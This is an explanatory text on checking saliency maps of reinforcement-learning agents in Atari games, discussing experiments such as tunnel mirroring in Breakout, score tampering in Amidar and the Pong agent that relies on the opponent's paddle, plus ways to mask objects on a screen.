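To test the tunnel claim, Atrey and colleagues took a frame in which their agent's blur map was bright around a tunnel. They reasoned that if the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the bright patch should follow the tunnel when it moved. They mirrored the wall of bricks from left to right, so that the tunnel appeared on the other side, and drew the map again. They then mirrored the ball and the paddle as well. The map did not show the same pattern around the tunnel in either case.

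They also slid the bricks sideways by various distances. The tunnel grew dimmer on the saliency map as it moved left and brighter as it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, its nearness might have explained the difference, so they repeated the test with the ball and paddle at the far left. The saliency still depended on where the tunnel was. Atrey and colleagues conclude that location confounds the link between tunnels and saliency. When a tunnel forms and the area lights up, an observer credits the tunnel with an effect that depends heavily on its position.

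Atrey and colleagues measured only saliency in this experiment, although the claim was about where the agent sends the ball. They also used a single trained agent.

Tosch and colleagues had already tested the behaviour, with a different agent and learning algorithm. For each brick in the wall, they removed all the others in its column, leaving a tunnel that was complete except for that brick, and measured how long the agent took to hit it. An agent that builds tunnels deliberately should go for the last brick wherever it is, or at least treat the left and right sides alike. But their agent cleared one central column very quickly, and took somewhat longer over the column to its left and some bricks in the upper left. The rest took about equally long. The median times ranged from 17 to 400 steps. They also saw the agent send the ball to predictable places however the bricks were arranged.

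### Should the bright patch follow the tunnel?

Atrey and colleagues assume that a learned policy should treat equivalent situations alike, so the saliency should hardly change when the tunnel moves. A person who understands tunnels would treat them alike wherever they are, but ordinary training doesn't force a network to do so. An agent that nearly always digs on one side gets little practice with tunnels on the other.

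Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, set out when a saliency map has to move with its input. Let g be a change such as a shift or a reflection, f the network and e the saliency map. If

f(g(x)) = f(x) for every input x,

then a faithful map should satisfy

e(g(x)) = g(e(x)),

which means that changing the picture and then drawing the map gives the same result as drawing the map and then changing it in the same way. The second equation is a requirement only if the first one holds. In one of their examples, a clothing classifier gives exactly the same probability of "T-shirt" to an image before and after a transformation, but the saliency map changes. Since the classifier treats both images alike, the fault lies with the map.

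For game-playing agents the condition needs a small adjustment, because a mirrored screen calls for a mirrored action. A policy is mirror-symmetric if reflecting the screen swaps its scores for left and right and leaves its other scores unchanged. The blur map's policy score at each point is the sum of the squared changes in all the actions' scores. If the policy is mirror-symmetric, reflecting the screen only swaps the left and right terms in this sum, so the policy score at any point on the original screen must equal the policy score at the mirrored point on the mirrored screen.

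Conversely, if the blur map of a fully mirrored screen isn't the mirror image of the original map, the policy isn't mirror-symmetric. Small differences could come from the digits at the top of the screen, which Atrey and colleagues did not mirror, or from the grid of points at which the program applies the blur. Apart from these differences, the asymmetry they found comes from the agent itself, and a map that stayed the same would have misrepresented the agent.

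Their other versions of the test can't establish even that. When only the bricks move, the tunnel's position relative to the ball changes, so even a perfectly symmetric player would respond differently. Sliding the bricks sideways also changes their distance from the fixed side walls, so the best shot may change.

The Breakout experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the human interpretation of the map than against the map itself. The claim "the agent aims at tunnels" is false if it means tunnels anywhere on the screen, and Atrey and colleagues conclude only that the hypothesis "does not hold for all possible tunnels". It could still be true of tunnels in one part of the wall. To show that the map is wrong, a researcher would have to show that it changes between two situations that the network treats alike, as in the clothing example.

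### The displayed score in Amidar

Amidar is a maze game similar to Pac-Man, in which the player has to travel every passage while avoiding enemies. A human has little reason to look at the score while playing, but in the maps of Atrey and colleagues' agent, the score was often as bright as the player's figure. They considered two explanations. The agent might have learned that a rising score goes with reward. Or, because Amidar runs the same way every time, the agent might use the score to look up what to do next, much as a driver might turn left when the odometer reaches a certain number.

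They changed the displayed score in four ways and let the agent play on:

- **Intermittent reset:** the score returned to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- **Random:** the score jumped to a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
- **Fixed:** the score stayed at one number between 0 and 200 for the whole game.
- **Decreasing:** the score started at 3,000 and fell by 1 to 20 at every step.

For each condition, Atrey and colleagues averaged 50 runs over the first 1,000 steps and compared the reward and the saliency of the score with those in normal play. All four changes affected the total reward, usually because the agent died early. They single out the two that made the score jump about, the resets and the random numbers, as degrading play. Yet the saliency of the score followed nearly the same course in every condition, so someone looking only at the maps couldn't have told which games were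 going badly.

They also calculated how closely the change in reward and the change in saliency went together. For object maps the correlations were:

| Change to the score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Intermittent reset | 0.274 |
| Random | 0.142 |
| Decreasing | 0.119 |
| Fixed | 0.041 |

Even the highest of these correlations accounts for only about 7.5% of the variation (0.274² ≈ 0.075). The paper's main text describes all but one of the correlations as statistically insignificant, but in its detailed results for object maps, every correlation except the one for the fixed score is significant. The significance levels mean little in any case, because they match a calculation that treats the 1,000 steps as independent measurements, and the total reward barely changes from one step to the next. Early deaths may also have produced some of the correlation, because Atrey and colleagues set the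 saliency to zero and held the reward constant for the rest of the run after a death.

The similar maps can still be accurate. An object map measures how much painting over the digits changes the output, and that change can be about the same whether the digits are right or misleading. The map can't show how the agent will play when the digits are misleading.

Misleading digits in the score display can disrupt this agent's play, although a human would ignore the display. But the experiment doesn't show that the agent needs the score, or which of the two explanations is right. An agent that used the score to look up its place on a route should also get lost when the score is frozen, but the fixed score is not one of the changes that Atrey and colleagues single out. Perhaps the agent mostly plays well enough without the score, and sudden jumps in it create combinations of score and maze that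 the agent has never encountered.

Retraining an agent without the display tests more directly whether the game can be learned without it. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) ran the reverse test with Sonic the Hedgehog. Their agent earned reward for moving right, and its saliency maps highlighted the scoreboard and timer in the corner, along with clouds and other background objects. An agent shown only the scoreboard still learned to reach the target reward of 5,000 on the training levels. The levels run the same way every time, so the agent could predict what came next well enough from the display.

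Song and colleagues trained agents on 47 levels, with the scoreboard either visible or covered by a black rectangle, and tested them on 11 others. Covering the scoreboard raised the average test reward from 1,052 to 1,141 for one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between training runs. In this case, the map had correctly pointed to something the agents relied on, but they did better on new levels without it.

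How much a network uses the score varies from game to game. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) examined networks trained to predict the reward from the screen. Removing the score made the predictions for Seaquest much noisier but didn't affect those for Breakout. In Seaquest, the score display changes at the moment the player earns the reward, so the network can predict the reward by detecting any change in the digits, without recognizing which digits they are. These networks predict rewards and don't choose actions, but an agent's value estimate could rely on the same shortcut.

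### Near and distant enemies in Amidar

While watching their agent play, Atrey and colleagues thought that enemies close to the player looked brighter in the saliency map than distant ones. A natural reading would be that the agent had learned to recognise nearby enemies and avoid them. To check their impression, they first recorded each of the five enemies' saliency and distance from the player (horizontal plus vertical) over 1,000 frames. They then moved the enemies nearer or further away and measured the saliency again.

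The table gives the range of correlations between distance and saliency across the five enemies. A negative correlation means that nearer enemies tended to be brighter. The table omits one object-map figure, −0.298, which must be a misprint for about −0.03, because the significance level listed with it fits only the weaker correlation.

| Map | Normal play | Enemies moved |
|---|---|---|
| Object | −0.275 to 0.119 | −0.063 to 0.039 |
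| Blur | −0.320 to −0.191 | −0.126 to 0.132 |
| Gradient | −0.145 to −0.055 | 0 |

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency and distance are at best very weakly related, and that people easily see patterns that aren't there. That is fair for object maps. In blur maps, however, all five enemies were somewhat brighter when near, so the pattern people saw had some basis. Most of that trend disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies directly, which suggests that something else in normal play, such as location in the maze, affected both distance and saliency. The trend persisted weakly for the enemy with the most data. The gradient results are zero for every enemy, which seems more likely to mean that the map registered nothing than that distance had no effect.

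This experiment also left the agent's behaviour untested. Tosch and colleagues had looked at whether Amidar agents avoid enemies at all. In the original game the enemies seem to travel fixed loops, so the researchers trained their agents with enemies that follow a stored list of positions. They then replaced these with enemies that bounced around the maze, turned at random or chased the player on sight. When the new enemies started close by, one agent did surprisingly well, but only because it used the game's jump button to get past them. Without the button it died quickly against every kind of enemy except the one it had trained with. The researchers conclude that agents may have memorised the enemies' paths rather than learned to avoid enemies.

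If Atrey and colleagues' agent played the same way, it did not need to track distance, and a map that did not reflect distance would have been accurate. The fixed paths also complicate the experiment, because an enemy that follows a stored list jumps back to its next listed position as soon as the game resumes, so moving it affects only one frame. One frame is enough to draw a saliency map, but not to find out whether the agent would have run away.

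### Adding up saliency by object and checking it against play

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier and colleagues routinely check saliency against behaviour. They call the average relevance on each object an attention profile. They recalculate it at intervals throughout training, compare it between groups of agents and repeat the main results with other kinds of saliency map. Then they change something in the game to see whether the agents behave as the profile suggests.

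The 50 inputs behind each profile stay the same throughout training, so any change in the profile must come from the network. In Breakout, agents of every type soon shifted relevance from the bricks and the score to the ball and paddle, before their play had noticeably improved. Later, DQN and QR-DQN, which learn Q-values, shifted relevance back to the bricks, while A2C and PPO, which learn a policy directly, did not.

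This difference suggests a prediction: changing the look of the bricks should hurt the first pair more. Beylier and colleagues recoloured the bricks and measured

Δr = (reward with the change − normal reward) / normal reward

so that an agent whose average falls from 400 points to 20 gets −0.95. They did this for ten agents of each type, averaging over ten games, after every million steps of training. DQN and QR-DQN fell to nearly −1, an almost complete collapse. A2C and PPO stayed close to 0. As a control, the researchers recoloured the score display together with the wall above the bricks, which altered a similar number of pixels. This had no measurable effect on any of the four, so the collapse wasn't a reaction to just any change of colour.

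A person would hardly notice the new colour, and comparing final scores would not have revealed the weakness, since QR-DQN scored about as well as A2C and PPO. These agents receive grey pictures, so the new colour changed only the bricks' brightness. The bricks stayed visible and in place, so the result does not show that DQN needs them. The agents that collapsed may have depended on the brightness they had always encountered, or the new shade may have disrupted how they processed the rest of the screen. A2C and PPO may well use the bricks' positions, which the test did not change.

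The unaffected score display is consistent with the Amidar experiment, in which the researchers changed the number itself. Here they changed only its colour, and an agent that reads the score could presumably still read it in another colour.

Beylier and colleagues also looked for the cause of the difference. DQN and QR-DQN learn from a replay buffer, a store of past moments of play that they reuse many times, and the researchers suspected that this led them to learn particular patterns of bricks. They trained new agents with buffers holding from 100 to a million moments. The share of relevance on the bricks rose with buffer size, from about 25% to about 60%, and DQN agents with smaller buffers withstood the recolouring better. This is stronger evidence than the original comparison between algorithms, which differ in many ways, because the researchers changed one setting and both the map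 and the weakness changed with it. However, they trained only three agents per setting, and the effect was less pronounced for QR-DQN.

### The two-ball test

In Breakout, Beylier and colleagues tested the profile by disturbing the picture. For Pong they tested it by giving the agent a choice. They wrote their own version of the game, in which the agent gains a point for getting the ball past the opponent and loses one for missing it, and trained agents on three variants:

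| Variant | Second ball | Reward for the second ball |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | None |
| Distractor | Yes | None |
| Dual | Yes | +1 for hitting it, −1 for missing it |

By the end of training, agents in the distractor game had more relevance on the first ball, and agents in the dual game had more on the second. This pattern was consistent across 50 agents per variant and also appeared with gradient, SmoothGrad and blur maps. Another 20 agents per variant, trained with the balls' colours swapped, gave the same result, so the agents weren't just responding to the brighter ball.

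The researchers then put 20 trained agents from each variant through 100 trials in which an agent could reach either ball but not both. Agents mostly went for the ball with more relevance. In the distractor variant, the profile gave the second ball some relevance even though it earns nothing, and these agents did sometimes go for it in the trials. A person who knew the rules would ignore that ball and might expect a good agent to do the same.

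This is a fair test because it could have failed, since an agent might have chased one ball while the map showed most relevance on the other. But it doesn't establish that relevance measures what an agent needs. The rewards alone could make an agent chase a ball and also make that ball prominent on the map, so the map and the behavior would agree even if the map poorly represented how the agent chooses. The variants also differ in more than their rewards. The second ball passes through the opponent's paddle in the dual game but bounces off it in the distractor game.

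Beylier and colleagues used the same approach to look for redundancy outside the usual games, in a task where a simulated arm presses one of four buttons. When the buttons were always in the same place, the agent could find them from the position of its joints and hardly needed vision. When the researchers trained agents with buttons that shifted by 10 centimetres, relevance on the buttons increased, as expected if the fixed layout had made vision redundant. Gradient maps differed in the same direction, but not conclusively in statistical terms. The agents with moving buttons averaged −4.5 points, against 76.4 for those with fixed buttons, so the comparison is between agents that had mastered their task and agents that largely had not.

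Profiles also depend on object size. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in their Pong game, the ball received much more relevance, even in an untrained network. Comparing agents on the same set of screens reduces this problem, since the ball is then the same size for all of them, but a ranking of different objects for a single agent remains doubtful.

Like an object map, a profile covers only things someone has listed in advance. Distances and speeds are harder to label because they don't occupy any particular pixels. The claim that an Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies is about distance, but a profile records only how much relevance falls on each enemy.

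## A worked case: the Pong agent that needs its opponent's paddle

In Pong, too, the feature that mattered was a distance. The agent controls the paddle on the right side of the court, and the console controls the one on the left. Each side scores when the ball gets past the other's paddle, and the first to 21 points wins. An agent's score is its own points minus the opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to +21.

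Delfosse and colleagues used PPO to train ordinary neural networks on images of the game. These agents averaged 16.4 points, compared with 14.6 for a human reference player and −20.7 for random moves. Saliency maps of trained Pong agents highlighted the ball, the agent's own paddle and the opponent's paddle. This would make sense to human players, who watch the ball to reach it, their own paddle to position it, and the opponent's paddle to aim past it.

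The researchers then made the opponent invisible. It still played as before, and the ball and the agent's paddle stayed visible. The agent's score fell to the level of random play, and it could no longer return the ball, although anyone who knows the game would expect it only to aim a little worse. Agents trained with DQN failed in much the same way.

This happens because the console's paddle follows the ball up and down with a small delay, so the paddle's height indicates the ball's. Delfosse and colleagues let a randomly acting agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded both heights every tenth frame, and found a correlation of 0.996.

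A rough calculation shows how useful that is. The court is about 156 pixels high. If the ball is equally likely to be at any height, its standard deviation is 156/√12 ≈ 45 pixels. Estimating the ball's height from the opponent's leaves a typical error of

45 × √(1 − 0.996²) ≈ 4 pixels

and the agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall. An agent that simply keeps level with its opponent will therefore meet the ball nearly every time. The correlation may be lower when a strong agent is playing, because it hits shots that the opponent can't reach. But the ball is then travelling away from the agent, which doesn't yet need to know its height.

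### How a decision tree exposed the shortcut

Delfosse and colleagues found the shortcut by building an agent whose decisions people can read, which they call a Successive Concept Bottleneck agent, or SCoBot. A concept bottleneck is a stage in a model where all the information has to pass through quantities that people have named in advance. A SCoBot works in four steps:

1. A program lists the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and colours. In these experiments it took them from the console's memory.
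2. Fixed formulas turn the list into relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these numbers.
4. After training, an algorithm copies the network's behaviour into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no comparisons that ends in an action.

In Skiing, for example, the tree steers right in one frame because the left flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally. In a frame from Pong, the tree chooses its move from the vertical distance between the two paddles and makes little use of the ball. This led the researchers to look more closely at how the opponent's paddle moves, and then to hide that paddle.

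The tree describes its own decisions exactly, but it only approximates the small network it copies. It does not describe the agents that play from pictures, which are separate networks with different inputs. It did suggest a hypothesis about those agents. Hiding the opponent tested that hypothesis, and the SCoBot failed the test as badly as those agents did.

This way of finding shortcuts also has drawbacks. Somebody has to choose the formulas, and without the ready-made relations the decision trees did worse in six of the nine games Delfosse and colleagues tried. The Pong tree was readable because the list of relations already included "vertical distance between the paddles".

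### The game can be played without the opponent's position

To repair the agent, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the SCoBot's list of objects and retrained it. The new agent averaged 17.5 points on ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for the SCoBot with the opponent on its list. It could also play the version with the hidden opponent. It wins by returning the ball at steep angles, which make the ball hard for the opponent to reach.

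Playing Pong well therefore doesn't require the opponent's position, although the first SCoBot needed it. The two agents score nearly the same on the ordinary game, so you can't tell from the score which one depends on the opponent.

Delfosse and colleagues gave some agents an extra reward for keeping their paddle close to the ball's height, and report that these agents didn't rely on the opponent either. The extra reward also helped beginners, who rarely score in Pong. An agent moving at random needed about 2,230 steps to win its first point, whereas with the extra reward a beginner hit a winning shot about every 820 steps.

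### Why all three objects light up

A toy policy shows how a map can mark all three objects when losing only one of them would change the move. Measure heights from the bottom of the screen, and let the agent move up if

0.9 × opponent height + 0.1 × ball height − own height

is positive, and down if it is negative. Suppose the opponent and the ball are both at 60 and the agent's paddle is at 40. The result is 54 + 6 − 40 = 20, so the agent moves up. Now set each height to zero in turn:

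| Height set to zero | Result | Size of change | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | – | Up |
| Opponent | −34 | 54 | Down |
| Ball | 14 | 6 | Up |
| Own paddle | 60 | 40 | Up |

A map that scores each object by the size of the change marks all three. The agent's own paddle is about three quarters as bright as the opponent's, and the ball is faint but visible. Only removing the opponent's paddle reverses the move, and the map doesn't show this. A gradient map would rank the objects differently. The agent's own paddle would be the brightest because its slope of −1 is the largest in magnitude, compared with 0.9 for the opponent's paddle and 0.1 for the ball.

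Checking for a reversed move is limited because it covers a single frame. Setting the agent's own height to zero doesn't change the move here, but over a whole game the result would always be positive, so the paddle would climb to the top of the screen and stay there. Only complete games, such as those Delfosse and colleagues ran, would reveal this.

The toy policy also shows why training doesn't correct the shortcut. If the weights were 0.1 for the opponent and 0.9 for the ball, the result in this frame would still be 20. As long as the two heights match, any split of the weight between them produces the same moves and the same points, so training on ordinary Pong hardly favors the ball. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that it may instead favor the opponent's paddle, because the ball flickers on the Atari's screen and the paddle may be the more reliable guide.

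### Redundancy, and why features have to go together

The ball and the opponent's paddle are largely redundant in Pong, meaning that they provide much of the same information, but a particular agent may not be able to switch from one to the other. In the hidden-opponent test, the ball was still on the screen, but the agents couldn't make use of it.

Other policies can switch. Replace the weighted sum with the larger of the two heights, so that the agent moves up if

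max(opponent height, ball height) − own height

is positive. With the same heights as before, the result is again 20. Taking away the opponent leaves the ball at 60, and taking away the ball leaves the opponent at 60, so neither removal changes anything. Taking away both gives −40, and the agent moves down. The table adds a third policy, which uses the plain average of the two heights.

| Removed | 0.9 / 0.1 weighting | Average | Larger of the two |
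|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Opponent | −34 | −10 | 20 |
| Ball | 14 | −10 | 20 |
| Opponent and ball | −40 | −40 | −40 |

For the policy that takes the larger height, a map made by removing one object at a time would leave both the ball and the opponent completely dark. A viewer might wrongly conclude that the agent needs neither, when it needs at least one of them.

Shapley values do give both objects credit under this policy, 30 each. But they give the same credits under the averaging policy, where removing either object reverses the move, even though this policy needs only one of the objects and the averaging policy needs both. To find out what a policy needs, a researcher has to remove the features one at a time and together, and look at each result.

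Pong has only three moving objects, so there are seven combinations to remove, but most games have far too many to test them all. Pairs of objects that carry the same information are the obvious candidates, and checking for a correlation like the one between the ball and the paddle is a quick way to find them. The HackAtari software can be used for these tests. Its *Modified Atari Games* lists the changes it can make to each game and says that users can switch them on individually or in any combination.

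Joint removal also has a limit. If a researcher hides both the ball and the opponent, no policy has the information it needs to position its paddle, so a collapse in performance shows only that the agent was using at least one of them. The researcher has to hide each one separately to find out which.

Delfosse and colleagues write that such Pong agents follow the opponent instead of the ball. The collapse with a hidden opponent shows only that the agents need the opponent. The averaging policy would collapse too, although it uses the ball just as much as the opponent. To show that an agent can do without the ball, one would have to hide the ball and leave the opponent visible. For the SCoBot, the decision tree partly supplies this missing evidence. For the networks that play from pictures, the claim that they need the opponent is well supported, more so than the claim that they ignore the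 ball.

### An earlier map with a dark ball

Six years earlier, Greydanus and colleagues had interpreted a quite different map of a Pong agent. Their agent beat the console in over 95% of games, often with what they called a "kill shot" that the opponent couldn't return. From watching it play, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the court and then aimed at the top. On the blur map, however, very little besides the agent's own paddle was bright as the ball approached, "not even the ball". They concluded that the ball and the opponent move so predictably that the agent hardly needs to check them, and that it had learned to win by carrying out a precise series of actions.

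The ball could be dark on the map for other reasons. The policy that takes the larger of two heights would produce the same map, with the agent's own paddle bright and everything else dark. Greydanus and colleagues blurred one small region at a time, so the opponent's paddle was still sharp whenever they blurred the ball. There could also have been redundancy across time, because their agent could have remembered where the ball was from earlier frames, which stayed sharp.

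Blurring the ball and the opponent together for several frames in a row could have distinguished between these explanations. An agent following a memorised series of actions would play as before, while an agent that gets the ball's position from either object would start to miss.

Once the kill shot was on its way, the map was bright around the ball. Greydanus and colleagues found this reasonable because neither paddle could affect the outcome any more. But that also means the agent can't have needed the ball to choose well at that moment, so the map showed the agent reacting to something it didn't need.

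Greydanus and colleagues also concluded that the agent had "overfit to the particular opponent". Later evidence supports that conclusion for other agents, though in a different way. In the version of Pong that Delfosse and colleagues used, the game repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time instead of carrying out its new choice. This makes a memorised series of moves unreliable, but the opponent still follows the ball, so an agent can still rely on the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

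### Missing information or an unfamiliar screen?

Unfamiliarity alone might explain the collapse, since the agents had never seen a Pong screen with only one paddle. Setting the opponent's height to zero in the toy policy has a similar flaw, because zero represents an opponent at the bottom of the screen. The move would reverse only if the replacement height were below about 38.

The retrained SCoBot doesn't help decide between the two explanations. It doesn't receive the opponent's position in either version of the game, so hiding the opponent doesn't give it unfamiliar input.

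A better test leaves the paddle on the screen but breaks the correlation between its position and the ball's. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) did this in *HackAtari* with a "lazy" opponent that stands still after hitting the ball and moves again only once the agent has returned it. Their program compares the ball's position in successive frames and, while the ball travels towards the agent, keeps resetting the opponent's position in the console's memory to where it last hit the ball. The game still draws every screen, and both paddles and the ball look the same as before.

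| Player | Ordinary Pong | Lazy opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained on ordinary Pong | 16.0 | −12.6 |
| Agent trained against the lazy opponent | – | 18.1 |
| Human participants | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Random moves | – | −20.1 |

The agent went from winning comfortably to losing heavily. The changed game isn't harder, since an agent trained on it scored 18.1. That agent also played from pictures, so a network of this kind can learn to meet the ball without using the opponent's movements. The human players, of whom there were only a few (at least three per game), were poor at both versions, but the change made little difference to them.

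The toy policy shows what probably goes wrong. Suppose the opponent has stopped at 20 while the ball has risen to 60, with the agent's paddle at 40. The weighted sum is 18 + 6 − 40 = −16, so the agent moves down, away from the ball. A policy that can play perfectly well with the opponent hidden can still be misled by the opponent's position. If the opponent stops at 80 and the ball drops to 20, the policy that takes the larger height moves up towards the opponent.

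Against the lazy opponent, the agent still did clearly better than random play. If it lost every game, it averaged about eight points per game. A flat shot arrives at roughly the height it left from, so the position of a motionless opponent may still indicate where some balls will arrive. An agent with the opponent hidden lacks this information, which might explain why its score dropped to the level of random play. The missing paddle may also have lowered the score further because it was unfamiliar. Comparing the two results can't settle this because they come from separately trained agents.

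Neuwirth and Riley (2021) had come across the same problem three years earlier in *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, although Delfosse and colleagues describe the shortcut as previously unknown. Neuwirth and Riley wanted an exhibit where visitors could play Pong against a trained network, so they wrote their own version of the game and programmed two opponents. One always tracked the ball, while the other tracked it only as it approached and moved up or down at random when the ball was heading toward the agent.

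Agents trained against the opponent that always tracks the ball were often winning after about 6,000 rounds. The agent trained against the partly tracking opponent never scored more than 15 points in a game, even after 10,000 rounds. But when Neuwirth and Riley set the successful agent against the partly tracking opponent or a human, it did no better than random moves. They suspected that it had been using the opponent's paddle as an extra indicator of where the ball was.

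Nothing was missing from the screen in this experiment, so the result is evidence against the idea that the agent fails because a paddle is absent. The evidence is inconclusive because a new opponent also leads to new situations, an explanation Neuwirth and Riley mention too. They then enlarged the ball from 2 pixels across to 6, reasoning that the agent could use a more visible ball in place of a paddle that tracks it. The resulting agent beat all their others and could compete with a human. The original ball is only about one pixel wide in the network's input, which is half the size of the screen, and that may be why the paddle was so much easier to learn from.

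Even the lazy opponent produces combinations that an agent rarely meets in training, such as a paddle at rest while the ball moves up the court. These combinations might confuse the network in some general way, and scores alone can't rule that out. A researcher could check by recording the heights of the ball and both paddles during play. If the agent is following the opponent, its paddle should drift towards the height where the opponent stopped, whereas general confusion should produce errors with no particular connection to that height.

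The shortcut is the better explanation on current evidence. It accounts for the results with the hidden, lazy and partly tracking opponents, and the SCoBot's decision tree showed the same shortcut. Unfamiliarity alone is a weaker explanation because agents fail whenever the opponent stops tracking the ball, even though every object still looks normal.

### The same test in other games

The first version of HackAtari offered 50 variations of 16 games. Delfosse and colleagues tested agents on nine of these variations and trained new agents on each, which helps show why a score falls.

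| Game and change | Agent trained on original: original → changed | Agent trained on changed game | People: original → changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, all cars black | 31.4 → 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 → 29.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 → 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 → 6,149 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 → 496 | 1,181 | 640 → 726 |
| Boxing, one arm only | 90.9 → 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 → −12.8 |
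| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 → 0 | 0 | 2,344 → 12,200 |

In Freeway, the agent lost about a fifth of its score when the cars were painted black, even though they were all still visible. Unfamiliarity alone can cause this kind of loss, which is a reason for caution with any test that changes how a screen looks. The loss was much smaller than the collapse in Pong.

In Ms. Pac-Man, the original agent lost most of its score when it played in a new maze. An agent trained in the new maze did almost as well there as the original agent had in the old one. Delfosse and colleagues conclude that the original agent had memorised a route instead of learning to find its way.

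The zero in Kangaroo is the weakest evidence about shortcuts in the table, although it looks like the most dramatic failure. The player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb up to rescue her joey, but agents usually learn to stay at the bottom and punch monkeys for points. The changed game has no monkeys, so those points are gone. An agent trained on the changed game also scored zero, because it never climbed high enough to discover that reaching the joey is rewarded. The drop therefore comes from the rewards and is little evidence of what the original agent needed to see.

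People did better on most of the changed games, several of which are easier for anyone who knows what the game is about. Some of the improvement could come from practice, since the participants always played the original first. They did worse in Boxing, where the change takes away a useful arm.

A larger study by Blüml and colleagues in 2025 confirmed that such drops are common across many types of agent, but a drop alone doesn't identify the cause. In Pong, the decision tree led the researchers to suspect a specific cause, and they made a change that tested it directly.

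The same reasoning applies whenever two features always occur together in training. Delfosse and colleagues compare Pong with CoinRun, a platform game where the coin the agent is supposed to collect always lies at the end of the level during training. When other researchers moved the coin, trained agents ran to the end of the level without it. A saliency map that marked both the coin and the end wall would look sensible, but researchers can tell which one the agent is heading for only by separating the two.

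Because these tests change only the game, they would work equally well on a vision-language model, which handles both pictures and text. Delfosse and colleagues propose using such models to guide agents in changing games, but they didn't test any as players. Even if a model trained on text about Pong could explain that a player should watch the ball, hiding the opponent's paddle would still be a good way to find out whether the model relies on the ball when it plays.

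## How to remove information without adding false information

In Pong, a researcher could have the game leave the opponent off the screen. Often, though, the researcher has only the finished picture and has to mask part of it by overwriting the original values. A network has no input that means "unknown". Each of the 28,224 brightness values has to be some number, so changing any of them creates a different screen. Greydanus and colleagues give the example of a grey square meant to hide part of a photograph, which might make an image classifier more confident that the photograph shows an elephant.

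Huber and colleagues found that some of their Atari agents gave strongly negative value estimates for a completely masked screen, so masking a large area may lower an agent's estimate regardless of what the mask covers.

### Five ways to hide an object on a screen

**Blur.** The effect of a blur depends heavily on the object's size. Greydanus and colleagues' version averages each pixel with its neighbours, using a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. Where the mask is at full strength, a single bright pixel keeps only

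1 / (2π × 3²) ≈ 2%

of its contrast with the background, so the blur practically deletes a ball one pixel across. The middle of a uniform band 18 pixels thick keeps more than 99%. A blur map could therefore show a small ball as bright and the inside of a thick wall as dark even if the agent relied on both equally. Objects of intermediate size turn into larger, dimmer shapes, which the network may process as different objects.

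Covering an object with a constant grey square removes the object's own pixels but adds a new colour and four sharp edges. In Pong, where the ball and paddles are plain rectangles, the agent could respond to a pale square as if it were a paddle. If the square follows the ball from frame to frame, it still marks the ball's position, which is usually the information the researcher meant to remove.

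**Painting the object in the background colour** avoids the new edges if the mask fits exactly. However, shrinking the screen blends the pixels at the object's edge with the background, so a tight mask on the small picture can leave a faint outline. Painting the object out at full size, before shrinking, prevents this. But even a perfect fill makes the space look empty. Pong's court has no ball between points, so painting out the ball gives the agent a picture that normally means the next serve hasn't come yet. In Ms. Pac-Man, painting over a ghost in the corridor's colour can also make it look as though the player has already eaten the pellet underneath.

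The researcher can copy in the same region from another frame so that every object looks normal, but choosing that frame is difficult. In Pong, the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball are closely correlated, so a frame that matches the ball's current position will have the paddle within about 4 pixels of where it already was, and the substitution removes almost no information. A randomly chosen frame does remove the information, but it creates combinations of paddle and ball positions that rarely occur in play.

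A single substitute can also be misleading, so testing many random ones gives a better estimate of how much an object matters. In the toy Pong policy from the previous section, setting the opponent's height to zero reversed the move. But if a researcher draws that height at random from the whole court, 0 to 156, the move reverses in about 24% of draws. Replacing the ball's height never reverses it. The opponent matters more than the ball either way, but a researcher who tried only zero would overestimate how often the move depends on the opponent.

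**Not drawing the object.** If the game doesn't draw the object, the screen shows whatever is behind it, with no outline. The object still affects the game, though. An invisible opponent returns the ball, so each rebound reveals where its paddle was at that moment. As with the background colour, the screen also looks as if the object doesn't exist.

How well a saliency map scores can depend on what replaces the hidden pixels. Huber and colleagues masked the whole screen, restored the pixels that a map ranked highest, and scored the map on how quickly the agent's value estimate recovered (higher is better). In Pac-Man, maps made with black squares scored 3.08 when the hidden pixels were black, compared with 0.53 for random maps. When the hidden pixels were random noise, they scored 0.54, compared with 0.85 for random maps. Maps made with grey squares scored 2.98 when the hidden pixels were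 noise, but about the same as random maps when the hidden pixels were black. Maps made by blurring showed the same pattern as those made with grey squares, although blurring is supposed to avoid dependence on any particular colour. Huber and colleagues conclude that such a map shows only how sensitive the agent is to the kind of change used to make it.

*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2024) compared four ways to fill in removed parts of the screen in Super Mario Bros. When the researchers kept only the parts that their method marked as important, the agent chose its original action on 97.8% of screens with the background as filler and 94.4% with blur. When they removed the marked parts instead, black lowered the action's probability the most. This larger drop may mean that black produced better maps, or that black patches disrupt the agent more.

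### Stacked frames and memory

An Atari agent that takes four frames at once receives the ball's position four times. Suppose the ball's height is 40, 44, 48 and 52 in successive frames. If a researcher hides the ball only in the last frame, its speed and its current height of about 52 can still be computed from the other three. The researcher has to hide the ball in all four frames and move the patch each time, because a patch over its current position would miss it in the earlier frames. Hiding it only in the last frame also creates a false event, since a ball that suddenly disappears normally means that someone has scored.

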